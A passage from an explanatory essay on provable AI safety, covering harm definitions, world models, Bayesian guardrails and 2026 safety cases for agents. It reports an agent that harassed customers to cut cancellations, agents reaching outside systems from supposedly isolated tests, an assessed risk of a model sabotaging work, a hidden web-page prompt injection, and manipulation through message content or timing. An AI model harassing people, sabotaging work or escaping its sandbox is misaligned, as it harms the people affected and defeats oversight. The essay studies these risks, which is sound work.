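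The newest projects are in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, argues that defenders could gain a lasting advantage in "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work solely by sending data to a computer. Only data can reach a program through its connections, so engineers can in principle describe everything an attacker might send and prove that the program handles it correctly. ARIA cites the HACMS programme's work on vehicle control systems, including a helicopter's, as a precedent and expects AI to make such proofs much cheaper.

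The definition excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with suppliers' software or measure a device's physical behaviour. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not reduce most of that cost. ARIA also warns that the specification, the model of the attacker and the unverified surroundings could contain faults, as they did in earlier verified systems.

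For this reason, ARIA funds attacks as well as proofs. Each team spends six weeks building and verifying a piece of software. An independent red team, which can watch the work throughout, then has a week to break the software, and the builders spend another week studying the results and choosing a new target. The longest projects have time for about eight of these cycles. Even if one team's software survived all eight attacks, the (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula would leave a one-in-ten chance that the next attack would succeed. The attacks are therefore much better at finding gaps in a specification than at showing that none remain.

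ARIA had planned to fund three to six building teams and one red team, and now reports that it is funding eight projects. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A further round opened on 4 September 2026, and applicants will hear the outcome by 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. If the first projects started on 1 September as planned, the red team's first attacks are due in mid-October, so as of early October 2026 nobody can yet say how well the new proofs withstand attack.

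## General-purpose agents

A grid controller issues a few kinds of command, and engineers know how to calculate what each one does. The AI systems that led people to ask for guarantees are much less constrained. An open-ended agent chooses its own steps, across tasks and settings that nobody specified in advance. Suppose a company that cooks meals for hospitals gives such an agent internet access and tells it to run purchasing without causing serious harm. The agent can look for suppliers, negotiate by email, place orders and pay for them.

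Some rules for this agent require almost no world model. A gatekeeper could check every payment and block any above £10,000 or to a supplier not on an approved list. Engineers could prove that no such payment gets through, much as they could prove that a DNA synthesiser never makes a listed sequence. But an approved supplier could still sell the company contaminated rice for £500. To cover that case, the specification has to define serious harm, and the world model has to include the people who grow, check, cook and eat the food.

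### What counts as serious harm

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition of harm as a starting point. It comes from earlier work by one of them, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, begin with a causal model, which is a set of variables and equations that describe how each variable depends on others. They give every possible outcome for a person a utility between 0 (the worst) and 1 (the best). They also set a default utility, roughly what the person could normally expect. An action harms the person if both of these conditions hold:

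1. The utility of the actual outcome is below the default.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The default separates harm from a mere failure to help. In the US, waiters depend on tips, so a customer who leaves nothing harms the waiter. In much of Europe, where waiters don't expect a tip, the same customer does no harm. The causal facts are the same in both cases, and only the default differs. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default and accept that reasonable people will disagree.

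The causal condition can count an action as a cause of harm even when the person would have been no better off without it. Suppose the agent orders a sauce that contains nuts, and a patient with a nut allergy falls ill. Without that order, the kitchen would have served another sauce that also contained nuts, so a test that only asks whether the patient would have been better off without the order would find no harm. Beckers and colleagues let the analyst hold some facts at their actual values, such as the fact that the kitchen never served the other sauce. With that fact held fixed, the patient would have stayed well without the order, so the order caused the illness.

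*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares the outcome with what a default action would have produced, instead of with a default utility. *Owner-Harm* (2026) covers only harm to whoever deploys the agent, and compares that owner's position before and after the agent acts. The definitions can differ on whether an ordinary decision is harmful, such as dropping a farm that has supplied the company for ten years.

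| Definition | What the outcome is compared with | Does dropping the farm harm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious test | What would have happened otherwise | Yes, if renewal would have left the farm better off |
| Beckers and colleagues | A default utility, and a better outcome under an alternative | Only if the farm could expect renewal |
| Richens and colleagues | The result of a default action | Yes if renewal is the default, no if dropping the farm is |
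| *Owner-Harm* | The owner's position before the agent acted | Not covered, because the farm isn't the owner |

Each of these choices has problems. Richens and colleagues argue that the definition with a default utility counts some actions as harmful that nobody would call harmful. Beckers and colleagues reply that under the rival definition, an agent that takes the default action can never do harm. If the default is to buy from the approved list, buying contaminated rice from an approved supplier doesn't count as harm. The *Owner-Harm* comparison gives the wrong answer when the owner's position is getting worse anyway. If the agent buys an expensive generator during a power cut, the company may end up worse off than before the cut, though much better off than if its freezers had thawed. The purchase counts as harm because it helped bring about the company's new position.

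Comparing the options in pairs can even produce a circular ranking. Suppose normal, holiday and storm weeks are equally common. Supplier A delivers 1, 3 and 2 days late in those weeks, supplier B 3, 2 and 1 days late, and supplier C 2, 1 and 3 days late. If the agent counts how often a choice leaves patients waiting longer than the alternative would have, then B does less harm than A, C less than B, and A less than C. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) constructs such a circle with three tuberculosis treatments and recommends ranking options by expected utility instead. Ranking by averages can't produce a circle, and here the three suppliers tie at an average of two days late. But an average doesn't show who is harmed, and it may be unchanged by a switch of supplier that saves one patient's life and leads to another's death.

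The verdict also depends on which alternatives the model includes. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. The manufacturer allowed for only two options, hitting the fence or doing nothing. Doing nothing would have injured Bob more badly, so the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob says that he would have swerved to safety if the car had warned him. If the model includes a warning as a third option, and Bob is right about his driving, the manufacturer can no longer justify the harm that way. Beckers and colleagues aim to show exactly what the dispute is about, not to settle it. When a purchasing agent has the whole internet available, someone can nearly always point to an option that the modeller left out.

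Even with an agreed model, calculating whether harm occurred may take too long. It is at least as hard as working out what caused what, and no known method does that quickly in every case. Beckers and colleagues expect little trouble in practice because they expect models to have few variables, so that a computer can check every possibility. Twenty yes-or-no variables have about a million combinations, but a hundred have about 10^30, and a model of a food company's suppliers, staff and customers would need far more than a hundred. The definition also covers only whether harm occurred, and Beckers and colleagues leave the amount of harm, which "serious" depends on, to a separate paper. The definition is an advance on having none, but Dalrymple and colleagues admit that applying it in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

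They also consider a rule that an AI system must never do what it "believes" to be harmful. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows how to formalize such a rule by calculating expected harm in the agent's internal model. People would not have to build the world model, but they would have to extract the agent's beliefs from its network, which nobody can yet do reliably. An agent that wrongly believed the rice was clean would also satisfy the rule.

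### Proxies and learned preferences

When a concept is this hard to define, engineers often measure something that usually accompanies it instead. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a proxy may track harm well in normal situations but fail once a system tries to optimise it, a pattern called Goodhart's law. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes an agent that a company tells to reduce the number of customers who leave. The agent discovers that messages that make customers feel guilty lower the cancellation rate, and escalates to harassment.

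Price could mislead the purchasing agent in the same way. Suppose one offer of rice in 1,000 comes from a seller whose rice is contaminated, and that these sellers always charge the least. A buyer who picks an offer at random gets contaminated rice one time in 1,000. An agent that compares 1,000 offers and takes the cheapest gets contaminated rice 63% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one offer is contaminated. Comparing more offers increases the risk, and a record of past purchases by human buyers would not reveal this.

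Dalrymple and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring that a system can satisfy its safety specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimizing after that. "Pay at most £2 a kilo" meets that condition, while "pay as little as possible" does not. But the company still wants low costs. If it gives the agent that goal separately, the agent will look for the cheapest order that the safety specification permits, and so will have a reason to exploit any gap in the specification that saves money.

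The company could instead let the agent learn what its managers want from their past decisions. This is called reward learning, because the result is usually a reward function that scores outcomes. But different preferences can produce the same decisions. If the managers have always bought from a mill that is both cheap and local, the agent can't tell from their records which of these they cared about, and another ten years of the same purchases wouldn't help. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most sources of data leave some of this ambiguity even with infinite data.

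People also make mistakes, so the learner needs an assumption about how their behaviour relates to their wishes. A manager who accepted three late deliveries may not have minded, or may not have noticed. Dalrymple and colleagues report that many methods are very sensitive to such assumptions, and that people usually can't interpret the resulting reward function. Even with a proof that the agent respects this function, people usually couldn't tell what the proof guarantees.

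One response is to make the agent treat its goal as uncertain. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person and the AI system share a reward function that only the person knows, so the system has a reason to ask questions and accept correction. Another response is to use AI to find cases where two candidate specifications differ, such as a cheap mill in another country, and ask the managers about them. Both should help a lot with everyday preferences. But the questions can only distinguish between specifications that a person or program has proposed. Managers may also have no settled view about rare disasters, which are the cases that matter when the failure probability must be very low.

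Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a specification can be easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. Engineers can state that a car must not hit anything, even though they can't formally state what it means to recognise a pedestrian. For the catering company, "no patient receives a meal containing an allergen listed in their records" is much clearer than "buy only from trustworthy suppliers". The first rule covers only one kind of serious harm, but the company could collect a useful set of such rules. To prove that the agent obeys them, the company would need a model of what the suppliers and kitchen staff do.

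### The people in the model

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to interpret. They remark that such a model would itself amount to AGI. Their solution is nondeterminism, as in the model of the lift's passengers. The proven limit for any action is then

the largest probability of harm under any permitted set of behaviours.

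This worked for the lift because no sequence of button presses could make it move with its doors open, but it works much less well for the purchasing agent. Suppose the agent wants to email a mill to ask for a lower price. If the model includes every possible human response, it includes one in which the email angers the mill's owner, who poisons the next delivery. The verifier must therefore reject the email. It must also reject sending nothing, because the model includes a case in which the owner poisons the delivery when no email arrives. Almost no useful action can pass unless a physical constraint prevents the harm regardless of what people do.

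The company can restrict the responses. Suppose the agent arranges 10,000 deliveries a year, one in 1,000 contains an undeclared allergen, and the model assumes that kitchen staff miss at most one in 100 of these. Staff would then be expected to miss at most one every ten years. But if they come to trust the agent and start missing one in ten, the expected number rises to one a year. The earlier records of staff checks would be accurate but still give the wrong limit, because staff behaved differently once the agent arrived. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar problem with self-driving cars, which other drivers may treat more aggressively as they get used to them.

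A crowd's behaviour is sometimes easier to predict than one person's. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann of ARIA, excludes problems that depend on individuals' actions unless something like the law of large numbers makes the total predictable. If 5,000 patients each have an even chance of choosing a rice dish, the total will almost always be within 150 of 2,500, so the agent can safely order on that basis. The calculation fails if the choices aren't independent, for instance because the patients have all seen the same news report about contaminated rice. It also can't predict what one person, such as the owner of a particular mill, will do.

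The agent itself might also try to manipulate people. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that a proposed solution is the only correct one. The AI system could then only give that answer or decline, which limits its influence to one bit of information. A reader of her post took this to imply that people are safe from manipulation by messages below some number of bits, but admitted that nobody knows the number. An agent that chooses from 1,000 approved emails conveys about ten bits each time, and one that writes its own emails conveys far more. An agent might also convey information through how long it takes to answer, which a proof about its words would not cover.

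Dalrymple and colleagues have a bolder reply to the claim that the world is too complex to model. They argue that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that can carry out complicated plans with high reliability, and that if a system can do that, it is reasonable to assume that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. The argument has some force, because a world too chaotic to model would also make long, delicate plans fail, including harmful ones.

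But a planner needs only one route that works, while a proof of safety has to cover every route. Suppose a fraudster knows only that about one employee in 20 will fall for a certain email. If the employees decide independently, the fraudster can send it to 200 of them and be more than 99.99% sure of fooling at least one. This crude model is good enough for a very reliable plan, but the catering company can't use it to predict which employee will be fooled, or to show that a different email will fool nobody. A planner can also watch what happens and try again, so its success may come from correcting mistakes instead of predicting accurately.

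Even if the AI system had an accurate model, people might not be able to read it, and guaranteed safe AI needs a model that people can audit. An AI system also doesn't have to be reliable to be dangerous. A system that causes a disaster once in a million attempts is far too dangerous by the standard of one in a billion, and we can learn little from its failures about whether anyone can model the world well.

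### Whether the problem has only moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that guaranteed safe AI has only "moved" the problem to the world model. Ammann answers that the world model can over-approximate. For example, the company's model could assume only that a delivery takes between one and 30 days, rather than predict each delivery time exactly.

She also points to a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which trained in a simulation. The contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber was the hardest part to simulate, and the researchers represented it with three extra springs. The robot beat most people, which shows that a simple model can be good enough for useful work, but Ammann acknowledges that this one has no certified limit on its error. The robot is still a good player if it loses an occasional point because of a bad simulation, but the catering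 company can't accept an occasional poisoning.

Moving a problem is worthwhile if it makes the problem easier to solve. Like Dalrymple and colleagues, Ammann values explicit assumptions because people can inspect and improve them. For the purchasing agent, stating these assumptions would overlap heavily with the direct threat modelling that Hatfield-Dodds prefers, since both would have to consider forged invoices, contaminated food and a supplier's sudden bankruptcy. A proof would also show that the gatekeeper's rules deal with every combination of the threats in the model, but it would not help with a threat missing from both analyses.

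Written assumptions can also be false. In 2026, AI agents reached real outside systems from tests that their developers had assumed were isolated, which is a case of model error.

Ammann's other main defence is to limit what the approach has to cover. Like Dalrymple, she considers it best suited to well-understood areas such as power grids and supply chains. She doesn't think it is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for safety to be specified formally. The purchasing agent falls on both sides of this division, since its order quantities and stock levels belong to a supply chain but its emails to suppliers are in natural language.

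The first reply to Ammann's post is evidently from Hatfield-Dodds, since the writer mentions his bet and the offer to make him a co-author of the 2024 position paper. He complains that advocates describe closed, well-understood areas when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but current or near-future AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. He adds that different advocates often make the two arguments. Ammann does give an answer in her post, which is that each application may be narrow, but one method could produce many of them, and secure software and infrastructure would reduce the damage that other AI systems could do. That is a good reason to pursue the work, but it doesn't show that the approach would make a general-purpose agent safe. Another reader asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used AI only where they could verify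 the answers.

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people can avoid agents by confining AI to the role of a tool. He argues that only a trivial loop in a program separates a tool from an agent, and that somebody will ask the tool which action to take next, feed the answer to a robot and repeat. In a comment on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro answered that a gatekeeper between the AI system and the world would make the loop harmless, as long as every pass goes through it. But he also worried that small models running on mobile phones might soon be capable of harm, and nobody can force those to use a gatekeeper.

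They mostly agree that nobody can usefully verify the weights of a large model. Ammann accepts this and says that the approach instead verifies what the model proposes to do. She describes a way to make this easier, called a black-box simplex architecture, in which the verifier only has to show that a simpler backup can still recover after the main controller's next couple of steps. It doesn't have to show that the main controller is always safe.

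This suits part of the purchasing agent's work well. If the company can cancel every order before delivery and return every delivery before anyone cooks it, the gatekeeper can let the agent experiment and check only that those options remain open, without a full definition of harm. But the company can't take back a bank transfer to a fraudster, a threatening email or a meal that a patient has eaten. Those actions would need a proof of safety or a person's approval.

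Hatfield-Dodds's last complaint was that the whole approach was "vaporware", a product announced but never delivered. Another reader thought it was unfair to say this less than a year after the position paper, and expected the projects that ARIA and others were funding to serve as tests. ARIA has since dropped the second phase of its work on physical systems, so the dispute remains unsettled, without the kind of demonstration Hatfield-Dodds wanted.

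### Limits on harm from many theories

A nondeterministic model doesn't assign probabilities to the possibilities it allows, so a mill owner who poisons rice after receiving a polite email counts as much as one who answers it. Bayesian methods instead give each theory about the world a probability and update it as evidence comes in. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues worked out how these probabilities could be used to limit the risk of an agent's next action without knowing which theory is true.

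Averaging the theories' predictions isn't cautious enough, because the true theory may be one that currently looks unlikely. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for theories that are both plausible and pessimistic. For data that arrive one after another and need not be independent, the central fact is this. If the true theory started with probability π, the chance that its probability ever falls below

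δ × π

is at most δ, however long the system runs. The reason is the same as for the gambler who starts with £1. While the true theory generates the data, one divided by its probability never rises on average, so it has at most a one-in-100 chance of ever growing a hundredfold.

A guardrail can use this by keeping every theory whose probability is at least δ × π, finding the one that predicts the highest chance of harm from the proposed action, and treating that prediction as the limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is always among those kept, so the limit is never too low. This holds for all possible actions at once, so an agent gains nothing by searching for an action whose chance of harm the guardrail underestimates.

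Suppose the catering company starts with 1,000 equally likely theories about its suppliers and sets δ at one in 100. It then has to keep every theory with a probability of at least one in 100,000. If one theory has a probability of one in 50,000 and predicts a 30% chance that the next order will poison someone, the guardrail sets its upper limit on the risk at 30% or more and refuses the order. Weighted by its probability, that theory adds only six in a million to the average risk. The guardrail is less extreme than one that permits every human response, but it can still refuse many good orders until the evidence rules out the theories that predict harm.

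How fast the evidence rules out theories depends on what the theories have in common. In the simplest case, each theory is a different rate of harmful deliveries, and all start out equally likely. After n clean deliveries, the weight of a theory with rate θ has been multiplied by (1 − θ)^n relative to a theory with no harm. With δ at 5%, the guardrail can't discard that theory before about 3/θ clean deliveries. To get the limit below one in a billion, the company would need at least three billion clean deliveries, the same number the 3/T rule gives. Bayesian methods can reduce this number only if a theory connects the company's deliveries to other evidence, such as the chemistry of the contaminant or the records of thousands of other buyers. The result then depends on whether those connections are right.

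The guarantee depends on two large assumptions. The first is that the true theory is on the list with some known minimum probability. If every theory on the list omits the actual danger, no amount of data will make the guardrail reliable. The second is that the computer calculates the probabilities correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues say that exact Bayesian inference is typically intractable, so they hope for good approximations from large neural networks that learn to sample theories in proportion to their probability, and from methods that follow many candidate theories at once. These methods give only asymptotic assurances, so after any finite time they may have missed an important theory. To help people notice such omissions, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest favouring theories that a program can translate into ordinary language and back with little error.

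Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simulated game with slot machines that can explode. This is a sensible first test because its designers know the true theory and can see when a limit is too low. But they also know that the true theory is on the list, which nobody could know for a real company's suppliers. Someone also has to define harm. The limit applies to one action at a time, so the risk adds up over a year of orders, as it did for the insulin pump.

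In 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that is developing what he calls Scientist AI, a system meant to explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. One intended use is as a guardrail for other companies' agents, blocking an action when the estimated chance of harm is too high. This would apply the Bayesian approach to systems much like the purchasing agent, but the theorem would not apply to a guardrail that relies on a neural network's estimates unless someone could also limit the network's error.

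### What developers claim in 2026

Companies already deploy general-purpose agents without any such limit. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic judged the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work to be very low but not negligible. It did not give a probability for this overall judgement. A verbal judgement is less informative than a number, but giving a number that the evidence can't support would be less honest.

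*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) illustrates what a numerical claim might look like with an example safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the example, an apparently fictional company, RobotCorp, deploys a coding agent for three months. The example defines unacceptable harm as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty over the lifetime of the products that the agent helps to make. This definition is far easier to apply than a general one because an accident investigator could say whether such harm had happened, but it leaves out damage other than financial loss, injury or death.

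The safety case also specifies that the claim covers every configuration of the agent during the three months. A configuration consists of the model version, the software around it and the agent's permissions. If the company gave the purchasing agent a new model or access to a second bank account, it would have to show that the claim still held for the new configuration.

RobotCorp's argument then divides the possible harms into those that involve human malice and those that don't, so that each branch can have its own share of the permitted risk. Each scenario must go to exactly one branch, according to its main cause. The writers' own objection to this rule is that nobody has yet tested it on scenarios with mixed causes. For example, if a dishonest supplier hid instructions on a web page and the purchasing agent followed them, the team responsible for malice and the team responsible for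 the agent's mistakes could each assume that the other had dealt with the problem.

RobotCorp claims that the probability of harm from malice is less than one in 20,000. Spread over three months of continuous running, that is about one in 44 million per hour, or about 23 times aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different harms and RobotCorp's covers only one branch. Even this weaker claim is impractical to test directly. By the 3/T rule, RobotCorp would need about 60,000 three-month deployments without such harm, or 15,000 years of running, and would then have to wait until the products were no longer in use.

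The figure therefore has to come from an argument, and for this branch the example leaves that argument to a separate safety case about misuse. A company that copied the structure for its purchasing agent would still need evidence about how often people will try to deceive the agent, how good they will become at it, and how often they will succeed.
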